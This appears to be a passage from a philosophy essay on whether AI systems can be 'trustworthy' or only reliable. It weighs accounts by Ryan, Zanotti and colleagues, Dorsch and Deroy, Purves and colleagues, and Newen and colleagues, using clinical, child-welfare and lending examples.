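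Ryan's practical worry is that calling software trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who make and use it. He argues that eBay's customers rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff, and that if an algorithm harms those customers, the people behind it have failed them.

Ryan's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of trust. Some philosophers hold that trusting someone is just rationally predicting what they will do, and AI could be trusted in that sense. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, because it leaves out betrayal and motive, but a defender of the rational account would deny that trust requires either. In the version proposed by Ferrario and colleagues, a doctor trusts a medical system once she relies on it without monitoring its performance, which Ryan would still call reliance.

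Examples can't easily settle this. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so they have no agreed cases for testing a definition. Everyday speech doesn't help either, because people also say they trust objects, such as their scales.

### What reliability leaves out

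Zanotti and colleagues avoid this deadlock by asking what the term "trustworthy AI" is for. They start from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which set out seven requirements. Accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one, "technical robustness and safety". The others concern human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues think a term that covers both reliability and these ethical demands is useful.

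On one account, trust in AI is a separate notion from trust in people. Both kinds of trust require reliability and something ethical as well, and both offer some reassurance to people who are vulnerable in a risky situation. The ethical part may be goodwill in a person, while in an AI system it includes fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. On this view, an AI system can be trustworthy even though it has no motives.

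One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these systems do as well as doctors in tests, but some have proved much less accurate on dark skin. This shows why fairness matters, but a hospital could discover the problem by calculating a separate truth ratio for each skin tone, so better evidence about reliability would partly address the concern. Their questions about who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and how much a doctor should defer to the software, are clearer examples of concerns that go beyond reliability.

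Zanotti and colleagues claim, less convincingly, that "reliance" can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. Their own examples of things people rely on include seat belts, and a passenger whose seat belt fails could die. A critic could also ask why a hospital shouldn't just demand fairness, transparency and oversight by name. Zanotti and colleagues object to a similar proposal, which would widen "reliance" to include ethics, because it would blur two different ideas and could encourage people to treat ethical questions as technical ones. But this doesn't show that the ethical demands need the word "trust".

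Dorsch and Deroy recommend calling a system "trustworthy" only when the word means more than "reliable". The word is often used more narrowly than in the European guidelines. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on trustworthy AI often focuses on technical attributes such as reliability, robustness and fairness, and overlooks the social setting.

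Dorsch and Deroy think users don't need a model to be morally trustworthy, as long as it is reliable and shows how reliable its outputs are. They limit this claim to models trained on data with known correct answers. Someone who lets her partner cut her hair for the first time has no record to go on, so she depends on her partner's good character. Dorsch and Deroy think users of a trained model aren't in this position, because they can find out how well it does its task.

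They also argue that good character wouldn't help with the main difficulty, which is knowing when to accept an output. If a perfectly moral person replaced the Allegheny tool, the staff would still not know which of that person's risk scores were correct. A confidence figure for each risk score, with an explanation, would be more useful to them. For example, the tool might report 90% confidence in a score because of a parent's recent drug charges, and add that its confidence would be 20% without those charges.

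This argument assumes that the model's record covers the case in question. The clinic had followed up only four patients on steroids, so relying on the model for such a patient was much like getting a haircut from someone who had never cut hair. Character could matter here, because a conscientious doctor who had never assessed a patient on steroids might look up the drug's effects or ask a colleague, while the model returned a score as usual.

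The known answers may also measure something other than what users need to know. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in future, not whether a child is in danger. A family could come to the services' attention repeatedly because of false reports. Even if the tool's confidence in its prediction were perfectly calibrated, staff wouldn't know how well the prediction measured danger.

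### Judging the institution or drawing up a profile

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) look for an account of trustworthiness that doesn't limit it to full moral agents or reduce it to reliability. They treat an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. They also apply the word "trustworthy" only to systems that help with "qualification problems", which are decisions about whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. The clinic's referral decisions would count, but predicting how many nurses the clinic needed next week would not.

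Purves and colleagues describe a trustworthy automated decision system as one that is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. A system could be competent without responding to those facts. For example, a bank's model might be good at predicting who will repay, but the bank might have no way to consider that an applicant's debts resulted from someone else's fraud.

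Limiting the account to qualification problems seems too narrow if trust is about vulnerability. A passenger in a self-driving car is at least as vulnerable as a loan applicant, although the car isn't deciding whether she qualifies for anything. Ryan could also accept much of this account without changing his mind about software, since he allows that people can trust organisations. If the system responds to morally important facts because of the bank's staff and rules, it may be clearer to call the bank trustworthy rather than the system.

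Another approach replaces the single verdict with a profile. TU Dortmund University's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* describes a proposal published in 2025 by Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen. They would assess any system, including a person or an institution, on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Objective functionality | How well the system does its main task, and whether anyone assesses and guarantees the quality |
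| Transparency | How open its processes are |
| Uncertainty | How reliable its data and models are, and how secure they are against misuse |
| Embodiment | How far it is physical or virtual |
| Immediacy | How far the user is communicating with it |
| Commitment | How far it can have an obligation to the user |

Under this proposal, a system can be trustworthy in some respects and not in others. Commitment is one of the dimensions, which accommodates Hawley's concern without making commitment a condition for every kind of trust. A chatbot can be a useful source of information even though, as Albert Newen points out, it makes no sense to expect it to keep promises. Newen and colleagues think that current systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars have severe deficits in most dimensions.

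The profile's dimensions don't all work in the same way. Better functionality gives users a reason to rely on a system, but it is less obvious that more immediacy does. A chatbot that seems more like a person may gain more trust without deserving it, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Repeatability has no dimension of its own, so an assessor would have to include it under functionality.

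Someone must also decide which deficits in a profile matter for a particular use. The clinic would hardly care that its model has no physical form and makes no promises. But weak evidence about patients on steroids would be a good reason not to use the model for them, even if it did well on every other dimension.
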